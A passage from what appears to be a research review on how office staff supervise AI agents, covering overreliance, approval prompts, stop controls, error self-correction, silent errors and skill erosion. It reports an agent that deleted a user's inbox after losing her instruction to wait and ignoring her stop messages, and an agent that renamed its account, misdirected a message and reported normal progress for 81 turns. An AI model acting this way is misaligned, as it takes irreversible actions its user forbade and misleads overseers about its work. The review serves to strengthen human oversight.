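One-sided arguments made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but in their figures the summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though by less. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the differences in wrong answers accepted amount to a few judgments.

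Participants most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful, although the group that saw it accepted the most wrong answers. Asking staff which display they find most helpful may therefore be a poor way for offices to choose one. Yan's participants also felt in control whether or not they blocked much overreach. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that people using agents often do not realise that their checking has lapsed.

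Clerks, unlike these participants, can consult a source that does not come from the AI, which can reveal errors that the agent's own account leaves out. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults, many of whom reported checking AI output, for example against other online sources. Their answers do not show how often they really check or what they catch.

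### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to interrupt the reviewer with a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think about a decision before they can go on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such features withhold information or make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's recommendation, and they reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. However, the designs that worked best were often the most frustrating to use.

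The benefit has not appeared in every study. *AI Watchdog* also cites one in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on work closer to an agent's. In the study, 214 people recruited online from a range of industries reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only had to click "Proceed".

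People who identified assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group. It was not significant against the group with no forcing function, which is the comparison an employer would care about most.

In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the result was reversed, and the assumptions group had less than half the "Proceed" group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The flawed drafts were also easier to judge than the sound ones in this analysis, but harder in the raw results. The researchers may have accidentally coded accurate answers as inaccurate in the adjusted analysis. If so, the corrected result would favour the assumptions prompt. As published, the experiment does not establish that either prompt works better than none.

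Interviews with 12 other people suggest how a prompt might help. Participants often went back to the source material to answer the questions, even if they had barely looked at it before. A clerk checking an invoice could be prompted to enter the quantity on the delivery note before the agent's figure appears. The clerk would have to open the note to do this, but could answer a general question about the agent's assumptions from the draft alone.

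*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. Checking would probably take too much effort if a prompt sent the clerk through six screens to find one quantity, but it might be easy enough if the prompt opened the delivery note at the right line.

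## Choosing when a person steps in

Checking an agent's work after it finishes is too late if the agent has done something that can't be undone. When an agent deletes files, sends messages or places orders as it works, the supervisor has to step in before it finishes. To do that, the supervisor needs to notice the problem and have a control that stops the agent in time. In February 2026, a safety researcher at Meta saw her agent deleting her email but could not stop it from her phone.

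### An agent that did not stop

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. Goldman (2026) reports that the setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue then gave the agent her real inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The real inbox was far bigger than the test one, and its emails filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at a time. OpenClaw then "compacted" the session, replacing older material with a shorter version, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent went on clearing out the inbox. A comment in one of its commands described trashing "EVERYTHING" older than 15 February that was not on a keep list.

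Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept deleting, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut the agent down there. Goldman writes that Yue lost her entire inbox, although the command in the screenshot spared recent messages and the keep list. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent later wrote her instruction into a memory file that survives compaction.

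Both of Yue's safeguards were ordinary chat messages. Her instruction to ask first worked only while it stayed in the context window. Blocking the agent from deleting messages through the email account's permissions would not have depended on what the model retained. Readers told Yue that a plain "stop" would have triggered OpenClaw's built-in stop command, but each of her orders to stop contained other words. OpenClaw (2026) version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Willison's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. The phrase must still be the whole message, and the release notes do not list "Stop don't do anything" among their examples.

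Alarmed people can't be relied on to type an exact phrase to stop an agent. An office would do better with a button that ends the agent's process or cuts off its access to accounts, and that works from wherever the supervisor is. Sheridan's operators had a stop button for their robot arm.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". Her professional knowledge of AI safety did not prevent it, because she needed to know what this particular program does when its context window fills up and which word halts it. Few clerks would know either, but an employer could put both on an index card. The weeks of testing were also misleading, because the test inbox was too small to trigger the fault. A trial on a full-sized copy of the mailbox might have triggered it. This is one person's account of one accident, so it is not evidence of how often stop commands fail.

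### Taking over from a machine

Yue only had to stop her agent, but a clerk often has to finish the job too. Suppose an agent freezes after entering some of the day's 30 invoices on a customer's website. The clerk has to work out which ones it entered, whether the last entry is complete and how the agent was going to handle the two with missing order numbers. When people have difficulty taking over like this, researchers call it the out-of-the-loop problem. They attribute it partly to lost skill and partly to poor situation awareness, meaning a weak grasp of what is going on and what it implies for the task.

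The classic experiment is *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, in which Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The participants' part in each decision depended on the level of automation:

- **Manual.** The participant decided without help.
- **Decision support.** The participant decided after seeing the program's recommendation.
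- **Consent.** The program decided, but needed the participant's agreement to go ahead.
- **Veto.** The program decided and went ahead unless the participant objected.
- **Full automation.** The program decided and went ahead, and the participant had no say.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. The problem was worse after full automation than at intermediate levels, where people had kept some part in the decision. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people who only watch a decision being made understand it less well than people who make it.

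Consent and veto correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale, so the result favours approval prompts over letting an agent run. But this holds only if the person actually weighs the decision, and many people in the approval studies did not.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a laboratory study in which people did a fast-changing control task. As long as everything worked, they benefited most when the machine carried out the actions. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if it had been carrying out the actions for them. Office agents also carry out actions, so the kind of automation that helps an office most in normal use may also make breakdowns hardest to handle.

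Both experiments measured how people coped after a breakdown, not whether they noticed silent errors. Delay also matters less in an office than in a cockpit. The clerk with the half-entered invoices can spend ten minutes reading the action record. The greater risk is that the clerk misjudges how far the agent got and enters an invoice twice.

### Agreeing on a plan beforehand

A supervisor can stay involved without a stream of prompts by reviewing the agent's plan before it starts work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, which compared four strategies on live websites with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved during it.

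Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but people using those strategies did not improve as much at correcting the problematic actions that were visible. Across the experiment, the choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problems people faced than how well they dealt with them.

In a hypothetical example, an agent working without a plan does something problematic in 30 of every 100 tasks, and the supervisor corrects half of these problems, leaving 15. If reviewing a plan reduces the 30 to 20 and the supervisor still corrects half, 10 remain. Without a plan, the supervisor would have to correct two-thirds of the problems to get the same result. Evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests that preventing problems is easier than correcting more of them.

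Checking an agent's plan can prevent only some mistakes. The Data & Society primer by Passi and Singh describes two points at which an agent's work goes wrong: when it turns a goal into a plan, and when it turns the plan into actions. A clerk reviewing the plan can strike out "pay all invoices under £500 without matching", but has no reason to object to "match each invoice to its delivery note", even if the agent later opens the wrong note. Yue's instructions were also sound at the start, but the agent lost the crucial one partway through.

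Plausible plans can mislead people, too. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The researchers varied whether people took part in planning, step-by-step execution, both or neither. The agent did well when the plan was good and people were involved in the execution where necessary. But people readily trusted faulty plans that looked reasonable, much as the Microsoft participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed sensible. Editing the plan is therefore useful, but people still need to watch the agent carry it out.

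Participants in the experiment by Chen and colleagues did not favour any one strategy on every measure. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for their judgment. A pause button does not help a supervisor who sees the agent tick a box and assumes the step is routine. Requiring more involvement will not solve this on its own, because supervisors may give the extra attention to the wrong moments.

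### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

The most encouraging results for live supervision come from an experiment on websites designed to manipulate their users. Such designs, often called dark patterns, include pre-ticked consent boxes, false countdowns and shopping carts with items the user didn't add. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two participants did half of the tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent, on the other half. The researchers did not tell them what the study was about.

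Before that, the researchers had tested six agents without supervision. The agents often avoided a trap by luck, for example by choosing the first reasonably priced item. When they recognised a trap, they often did nothing if avoiding it would have taken an extra step. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted that a box for sharing personal information was "already checked" and left it checked. It also saw a duplicate item in a shopping cart and went to the checkout anyway. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 designs by itself and stopping to ask for confirmation on the other five.

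The table shows how often people avoided the manipulation on those five, with an average for the rest.

| Manipulative design | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Consent settings already selected ("bad defaults") | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
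| Relevant information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Average of the other 11 designs | 89.9% | 98.4% |

Averaged over all 16 designs, people avoided 72% of the manipulations when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but that count includes four in which nobody fell for the design either way. People did better when supervising in ten tasks and worse in two.

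Supervisors were much better at avoiding unwanted settings than people who filled in the same forms themselves. Someone busy with a form skips over a ticked box out of habit, but someone who is only watching may notice it. Supervisors also stepped in as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and they nearly always looked closely when it asked for confirmation.

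Operator could already avoid the 11 designs in the bottom row by itself, though, so the 98.4% is weak evidence of how well people supervised it. The outcome depended much more on the supervisor for the five designs where Operator stopped to ask. People avoided the manipulation in those cases only 54% of the time on average, which is still better than the 33% they managed alone.

The scoring also favoured supervisors who were quick to object. Participants watched a recording of Operator at work. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. Every website was manipulative, so someone who skipped every task would have scored 100%. Participants did avoid some manipulations by giving up on the task without identifying what was wrong. In an office, the work still has to be done. A supervisor who also stops the agent on honest websites raises false alarms, which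 the experiment could not measure.

Each percentage is based on about 11 people. The figures for bad defaults are consistent with 4 out of 12 people working alone and 8 out of 10 supervising. On its own, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25, but it is the largest of 16 comparisons, so the true difference may well be smaller. The recording also matters because participants could pause it, had no real money at stake and could not take over the browser, whereas Yue faced a live agent that kept working while she typed.

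When people supervised the agent, they also focused on what it was doing and saw less of everything else, which the avoidance rates do not measure. Asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they answered "no" 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. One said of the products on a page, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised only after going back to the website that the pack might be smaller. A clerk who watches an agent order printer paper may similarly confirm that it chose the right size and address, but not notice that the pack next to it cost half as much.

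The display contributed to this. It showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other, and eight participants said they switched back and forth and missed things. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Several wanted the agent to fill in forms and search through settings but let them choose between products. One asked for the top three options instead of a decision. That would show the person the alternatives again and require them to choose, which, if Endsley and Kiris are right, should also leave them better prepared to take over.

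### Mistakes that agents correct by themselves

A supervisor who notices a mistake still has to decide whether to act on it. Shyamal Anadkat, a former engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that an agent that gets 95% of its steps right becomes "chaotic" over a 20-step task. If mistakes were independent and never corrected, only 36% of such tasks (0.95²⁰) would end without one. But agents correct many of their own mistakes as they go.

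In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 records of agents working in desktop programs and on websites to measure how many errors were corrected. They found 1,403 errors, such as typing an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. Two AI models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every one. An error counted as corrected only if the record showed that the problem was gone.

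| | Errors | Corrected without help | Typical time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks | 1,202 | 54.8% | 2 steps |
| Web tasks | 201 | 32.8% | 3 steps |

At the desktop rate, 63% of Anadkat's 20-step tasks would end with no uncorrected mistake, instead of 36%. The lower rate for web tasks comes from one agent whose records had no screenshots, so it may not reflect websites in general.

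These figures suggest that a supervisor who stepped in at once for every desktop error would do so needlessly roughly 55 times in 100. Waiting two steps would let the agent correct about 27 of those 55 errors itself. The supervisor would then step in about 73 times, and 45 of those interruptions, or 62%, would be necessary. Waiting much longer has less benefit, because the remaining corrections are spread out, and the slowest took 78 steps.

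Better models needed less help. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, the agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 44% of its errors, and the one built on the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64%. Current models are stronger still and may correct more. If so, a supervisor who interrupts at every error will waste more effort.

Seeing an agent correct one mistake, however, is little reason to watch it less closely. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they corrected every error the researchers had marked. They completed 18% when they corrected only some, no better than the 21% when they corrected none. Duan and colleagues also found that after correcting one error, agents corrected 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of other types. The researchers suggest that agents learn from the first correction, which would be another reason to leave them alone. But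 the pattern could equally arise because some types of error are easy to correct every time.

Software might help decide which errors need a person. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict, when an agent made an error, whether the agent would fail to correct it. Depending on the agent, the program identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that stayed uncorrected, and about seven in ten of its warnings were right. That is better than interrupting at every error, but the program started from errors that had already been found, and an office would need a way to find them first. Duan and colleagues also did not test any interventions, so it is unclear whether a person who stepped in would have rescued the task.

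### How long to wait

Whether to wait depends on what the agent could do in the meantime. Let C be the cost of interrupting, r the chance that the agent corrects the error during the wait, and D the extra damage if it does not. Interrupting now costs C. Waiting costs nothing if the agent recovers, and C + D if it does not, so its average cost is (1 − r) × (C + D). Interrupting immediately is better when

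D > C × r/(1 − r).

For a wait of two steps in a desktop program, r is about 0.27, half of 54.8%. If an interruption takes two minutes of the clerk's time, stepping in at once is better whenever two more steps by the agent could add more than about 45 seconds of repair work. While the agent is filling in a draft that nobody else will see, two more steps add almost no repair work, so the clerk should let it continue. When the agent is emailing suppliers or deleting messages, the clerk should stop it immediately, even though it might have corrected itself. Knowing what each action can damage is therefore more useful to a supervisor than knowing how often the agent recovers.

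Checking an agent's work only at the end can waste effort, because later steps build on earlier mistakes. If an error at step 3 of 20 spoils everything after it, a check at the end means redoing 18 steps, while a check after step 5 means redoing three. Checking after every step would avoid this waste but bring back the constant prompts that people stop reading.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of this trade-off to decide where in a task an agent should ask for confirmation. In the study, 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Tasks took 13.5% less time with checks partway through than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the earlier checks. These results cover only speed and preference, and people's preferences have been a poor guide to how many errors they catch.

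Such a check makes sense after the clerk's agent has matched the invoices to their orders and delivery notes, but before it drafts any payments. A wrong match is still easy to fix then, and the clerk can look at all the matches together instead of answering a prompt for each.

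## Silent errors, visible failures and knowledge of the work

A well-timed check helps only if the clerk can see which match is wrong. Some errors are easy to spot because a program rejects the result or shows an error message, but others look like finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues planted both kinds in a coding agent's output and watched how 36 people responded.

The participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python programming. Each completed six short tasks, such as sorting out class schedules or adding up members' charges, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent's code was correct once, silently wrong once and visibly failing once, in an order that varied between people. Participants could move on only when the code passed automatic checks. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions and did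 not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

### A refund that disappears

In the billing task, the code had to work out what each member owed. An approved charge adds to the total, a refund reduces it, and a cancelled charge doesn't change it. The silently wrong version passed the automatic checks but ignored refunds as if they were cancelled charges. If a member paid a £40 charge and then got the £40 back, the total should be zero, but this code would give £40.

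Participants could find the error by reading the code or by trying a charge with an equal refund. Rerunning the example that came with the task might not reveal it, and trying a cancelled charge would not, because the code handled cancellations correctly. In the visibly failing version, the code returned an empty result even when there were charges to add up. The checks failed, and a comment explained what was wrong.

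### Confident misses

Participants found and fixed 39% of the silent errors with a recorded outcome (28 of 71), close to the managers' 41% detection rate. The study gives no comparable rate for visible failures because nobody could move on until the checks passed. Dissanayake and colleagues write that people readily identified the visible failures, but those errors were also cruder and the comment pointed them out, so the study can't show how much the warning itself helped.

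Even without a warning, large errors can be easier to catch than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off.

After each coding task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where a silent error got through. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error.

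Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar problem among 86 Python programmers who judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about how a piece of code behaves. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

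Time was a better indicator than confidence of whether participants in the coding-agent study dealt with the silent error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time must have come after they found the error, since fixing and retesting code takes time. But people spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a scheduling task and fixed its error in only one of 12 attempts, while they spent 6.1 minutes on billing and fixed its error in nine of 12. A minimum review time would probably do little to help a clerk who doesn't know what to look for.

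Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing on tasks where they fixed the silent error (62%) than on tasks where they missed it (43%). Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished the two outcomes. An employer who judged reviewers by their keyboard activity could mistake careful reading for idleness.

### Where the checks went wrong

Few people skipped checking altogether. The table follows the silent errors through each stage of a successful check.

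| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required automatic checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors without a targeted test, which makes 28.

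The biggest drop was between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people did only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to check for. One participant ran the tests and, when they passed, "assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the code ignored capitalization, so they tested it themselves and the code failed.

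A clerk who re-adds an invoice is doing a general check. The total may be correct even if half the goods never arrived. Comparing the quantities with the delivery note is a targeted check, because it could show that the draft is wrong.

Five people in the study focused on a plausible risk unrelated to the error. Another five produced evidence of the error but did not realise what it meant. A clerk might similarly see eight boxes on the delivery note and ten on the invoice, and assume the other two came separately. In four more cases, participants recognised the error but failed to fix it.

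Failed runs by real agents often contain such evidence too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failures by multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Only 31% of the runs included a warning from an agent or tool that something had gone wrong. An AI model classified the failures, so these figures are approximate.

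They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who opened the message would have seen the wrong recipient, but the status reports would have looked normal.

### Feedback between rounds

Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35). In the second round, more of their checks addressed a specific risk and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often. They failed to recognise the error in four of the 15 first-round tasks where they had evidence of it, compared with one of 20 in the second round.

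The improvements in recognising and fixing errors were statistically significant after allowing for differences between tasks, but the increase in targeted checks was not. Average confidence on the silent-error tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09, so after feedback participants checked better but were no better at sensing when a check had failed.

All participants got feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The feedback also revealed that the study contained hidden errors. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. A clerk has less reason to expect a hidden error in the next invoice. An employer could provide similar feedback by having someone recheck a sample of approved payments and point out any errors the clerk missed.

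### After a visible failure

In the main experiment, participants caught about four in ten silent errors whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure in that round. People often say, however, that an obvious mistake makes them more careful. In earlier interviews, one AI user recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

The timing may have mattered. When the silent error came immediately after a visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more careful and that a single success undid the effect.

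The 9.1% comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It is also lower than their explanation predicts. If the extra care had merely worn off, people should have gone back to catching about 39% of silent errors, the rate before a visible failure. A correct task might have made them less careful than they were at the start, but chance probably explains part of the gap.

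Even so, an office should not expect an occasional error message to keep its clerks alert. An agent that gets 3% of drafts wrong produces about 32 correct ones for every error, so any extra care would have to last through far more correct drafts than it did in this experiment.

### Skill at the task and experience with agents

The most relevant result for office staff is that people who knew Python better fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. People who often handed multi-step tasks to AI were not detectably more thorough or successful than those who seldom did.

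The groups were small and uneven: six beginners, 23 intermediate programmers and seven advanced ones. Each person faced two silent errors. The beginners fixed about two of their 12, and the advanced group fixed about eight of 14. One more success would have raised the beginners' rate to 25%. People also rated their own skill, so a modest programmer might choose a lower level than a boastful one of equal ability.

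The tasks a person was assigned could matter as much as their skill. Participants fixed 8% of the errors in a scheduling task and 25% in an attendance task, but 75% in billing and 50% in a task about merging labels. Someone assigned scheduling and attendance would have an expected success rate of about 17%, compared with 62% for someone assigned billing and label merging. That gap is slightly wider than the one between beginners and advanced programmers. The researchers varied the tasks between people, but six or seven people per group are too few to be sure that each group got an equally hard mix.

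Among the 36 people, the correlation between Python skill and success was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a group this size, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so this result is barely significant. With so few people, the study could also easily have missed a modest benefit from experience with agents. In addition, people can use agents often without knowing how they fail.

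There is still good reason to expect the pattern to hold for invoices. People caught errors by thinking of something that had to be true and finding a way to test it. In the coding tasks, Python skill helped with the test, but people sometimes knew the rule from other experience. Anyone who keeps accounts knows that a refund reduces a balance, which may be why so many people caught the billing error. A clerk with no Python would know what to test in that task but not how. With an invoice, the clerk usually knows both, because the test is to open the delivery note or phone the warehouse.

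### The same pattern in other work

The closest comparable study outside ordinary programming is *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026). In it, 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company received an agent and a data-analysis assignment. The assignment involved code, but the hidden flaw was in the reasoning.

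Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave the company. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent tended to invent a "leaver" category from some of the figures and then use the same figures to predict it. This is like classing everyone who sends few emails as a likely leaver, then finding that sending few emails predicts leaving. The resulting model appears to be more than 90% accurate but contains no information about who actually resigned.

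Fifteen people produced a model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the people who made them noticed. Ma and colleagues classed participants as experts or novices based on how participants rated their own data-science experience and confidence. The flaw appeared in seven of the nine novices' models and four of the six experts'. Only two people noticed or deliberately avoided it, and both were experts.

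Experts also understood their results better, scoring an average of 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One expert who understood little of the result had passed the work to three more agents and run out of time before reviewing it.

Novices could often make only general checks. One asked the agent whether its work met all the listed requirements, and another had agents criticise each other. Both handed in complete work but missed the flaw. A third kept reading the agent's output despite admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues".

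Participants then reviewed a finished analysis without AI. Seven in ten objected that it left out employees who had not adopted a piece of software. Nobody noticed that it described a correlation of almost exactly zero as a real negative relationship. The text stated the exclusion, but finding the second error required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. Finding a mismatch between an invoice and a delivery note requires the same kind of comparison.

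The seven people who understood their work best completed less of the assignment, averaging 30% compared with 76% for the other 11 with a score. An employer who counts finished tasks would favour the second group. The study had only 20 participants, all from one company, so its results can only suggest what larger studies should test.

Medicine offers a starker example of the value of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% in every group to 20% among inexperienced readers, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46%, still less than half, among the very experienced.

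Accounting is closer to the clerk's job. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports on research by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, who surveyed 277 accountants and studied detailed records from 79 firms. Senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, but junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was marked as uncertain. Warnings may therefore help junior staff least, although they need them most. The researchers, quoted by CFO Dive, are more cautious, saying only that less experienced accountants may rely on the software when its confidence is low, or make too little use of its suggestions. Senior accountants also have more authority to overrule the software, so knowledge may not be the only reason for the difference.

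Self-rated knowledge made little difference in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng, 2026), but the researchers planted no errors for participants to catch. In the study, 85 people looked for ways to cut a household's energy bill with help from ChatGPT. The researchers compared groups with high and low self-rated knowledge of home energy and of AI. Only one of 20 measures differed significantly between the groups, and knowledge of AI accounted for that difference. With 20 tests at the usual 5% level, one such result would be expected by chance. The study therefore shows that novices can get similar help from an AI, not that they can notice when it is wrong.

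Knowledge of the work can also mislead people. In an experiment in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), lawyers interpreted a supply contract for bottles. Those who got it wrong mostly assumed that the buyer's obligation covered only signed purchase orders, which is a common and sensible arrangement, but this contract tied the obligation to forecasts. AI models also gave the usual interpretation even when the researchers reversed a contract's terms.

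An experienced contracts manager and an agent could therefore make the same mistake about an unusual clause, and the agent's draft would look right because it matched what the manager expected. Invoices are more standardised, so experience should mislead a clerk less often. It could still mislead a clerk who approves a draft from memory when a familiar supplier has negotiated new terms.

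## Loss of skill among accountants, pilots and endoscopists

People who know the work catch more silent errors, but most of them learned the work by doing it. Once an agent matches the invoices, the clerk no longer gets that practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this matters, with examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Taking over requires the skill to control the process by hand and the knowledge to work out what went wrong, and both fade without use. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long time spent only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. But operators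 usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation.

Bainbridge also explained why some obvious remedies fail. Calling a more senior person does not help if that person is out of practice too. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for experience, because people develop this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing the results. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. She warned that an automated plant depends on skills that the first people to monitor it learned by running it by hand, and that their successors may never acquire.

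This argument rests mostly on reasoning and doesn't show which skills fade or how fast. Studies of accountants, pilots and endoscopists (doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera) partly answer those questions.

### Accountants who lost track of a step

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Northern European accounting firm, which it calls AccComp. The firm has nearly 1,000 employees, and the accountants interviewed keep the books of other companies. During interviews about automation in 2016, three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling with a task they used to manage.

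The task was fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value. In AccComp's country, a company's accounts and its tax return often use different figures for this. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. In its accounts, it spreads the cost evenly over ten years, at €10,000 a year, but for tax it deducts 25% of the remaining value each year. The tax deduction is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second, so after two years the client has deducted €23,750 more for tax than in its accounts. If nobody records the difference each year, the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace.

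In 2008 AccComp bought a program that did nearly all of this. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. One accountant with 15 years at the firm said "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

Seven years later, managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that lacked these functions, because they wanted the whole firm on one platform. The accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that did not add up. Nobody had recorded the differences between the tax and accounting figures since the change. One accountant said they had not known that the old program did this, or that "it is something that should be done". AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's supplier to correct the reports.

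Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a self-reinforcing loop. People can make a difficult task easier by practising it attentively, which takes years, or by handing it to software, which helps at once. When the software works well, close attention seems unnecessary, and skill declines. The task then becomes harder to do by hand, which gives people even more reason to rely on the software. The researchers compare this to drinking coffee instead of getting enough sleep.

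The accountants at AccComp became less attentive. They rarely opened the feature that explained the program's calculations. One often stopped listening during internal training, because the program already took the rules into account. Another copied the program's suggested replies to questions from the tax office. The accountants also sent the program's reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for their contents.

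A second loop operated at the firm level. The program saved time and caused no visible problems, so managers saw little reason to enforce training. They had appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others, but they only encouraged the others to attend and never tested their knowledge. The appointed accountant left soon after the firm dropped the program.

The loss went unnoticed because the program worked so well. Before 2008, mistakes in the reports regularly prompted questions from the tax office, which showed the accountants what they had misunderstood. The program eliminated most of those mistakes and the questions they caused. The accountants' loss of skill would have shown only if they had needed to use those skills. The head of the unit later asked where certain numbers in a tax report came from, and was surprised to hear that they came from the program's report.

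The accountants regained their skills slowly, by studying old client files and tax law and working backwards from the program's spreadsheets to find out how it had calculated depreciation. AccComp made training compulsory and held workshops on example cases. By mid-2017, about two years after the firm had decided to drop the program, their skills were clearly improving.

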